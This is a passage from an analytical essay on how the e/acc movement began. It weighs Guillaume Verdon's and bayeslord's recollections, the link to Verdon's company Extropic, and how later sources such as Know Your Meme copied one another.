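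One of Verdon's explanations is hard to reconcile with the dates. On Manifold he said that when he came to the San Francisco Bay Area, "three and some change years ago", concern about AI safety was the only ideology there, and he thought it needed a counterbalance. Counting back from mid-2026 puts his arrival between mid-2022 and mid-2023, after e/acc already existed. What he found there may well explain why he kept promoting the movement, but it can't explain why he helped start it unless he was thinking of an earlier visit or had already formed the same impression from a distance.

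He has also made his tweets harder to use as evidence of his beliefs. He told Fridman that Beff began as a character who took his real thoughts "to a bit more extreme", and that he would probably favor work on AI safety if nobody were doing it. If this is true, the anger of June 2022 was partly a performance. The account is plausible, but it is also convenient for a chief executive because it lets him disown the tone of his tweets while keeping the followers he gained from them.

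### Memory, publicity and the company

Both founders remember e/acc taking off quickly. In March 2023 bayeslord said that the group "very quickly" had a kind of virality on its hands, and in 2026 Verdon said that the July notes "went viral". Yet the outsiders' posts about e/acc that Know Your Meme preserves from 2022 got only about 200 likes each. The notes may have spread fast among a few hundred people who mattered to the authors, or both men may be remembering some of the excitement of 2023 as if it had happened in 2022.

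Interviewers also encourage optimistic accounts that treat the founding as important. Hsu told Verdon that the documentary had become too gloomy and welcomed him as a source of "positive energy". Greer told him that he would be in the "one-page summary" of this period of history. A guest addressed in these ways will naturally talk about optimism and is unlikely to say that he and his friends were mostly just having fun.

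Verdon's belief in hyperstition gives him another reason to present the founding as intended. He says on The Last Invention that people who believe they can change things will change them, and adds, "I'm an example of this," but he would be a poor example if the movement had started by accident. He may sincerely remember a lucky joke as the first step of a plan.

The story has also helped his company, Extropic. An engineer who gives up a safe job, moves into a basement and builds something from nothing is a familiar hero to investors and recruits. In the March 2023 Space, while still anonymous, Jezos made a political argument to Andreessen and the other listeners that "we have a responsibility" to increase "the density of compute", so that a few owners of giant computers would have less of an advantage. His company, still unannounced, was already designing hardware for that purpose. That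 December, under his own name, he told Fridman that he was working on increasing "compute density".

He may have founded the company because of the argument, so that doesn't make the argument insincere. In 2026 he admitted to being "biased" when he predicted that physics-based computers like Extropic's would drive the next boom in AI. But he and his company now share a reputation, and he can no longer describe the beginning of e/acc without also describing Extropic's.

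### Retellings from 2024 to 2026

Writers who did not witness the founding have mostly repeated one another. At the end of December 2023, a *Business Insider* article quoted by Language Log still called e/acc's exact origins "unclear". Later explainers sound more certain but offer no new evidence.

Know Your Meme's *What Is Effective Accelerationism*, a short guide based on the site's longer entry, credits the first document to three users and leaves out bayeslord, whom @creatine_cycle had tagged in his tweet. It also misspells swarthy's handle, @zestular, as "@zetular". The longer entry contains the same misspelling, but elsewhere it spells the handle correctly and says that swarthy published the newsletter. The guide's writer evidently copied the sentence with the misspelling and changed the single publisher to a group of authors.

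The Spark Online credits the May post to all four accounts. It lists Verdon as @BasedBeffJezos, but he was @BasedBeff when the post came out, so the list probably comes from a later page. It quotes a separate website for e/acc's beliefs. In 2025, Benjamin Noys described the movement as it was after investors had discovered it.

These retellings repeat a few sentences copied from page to page, so they don't independently confirm the story with four authors. The only new testimony since 2023 about how the May post came to be written is Verdon's remark about the notes, and swarthy, who could confirm or correct it, hasn't done so.
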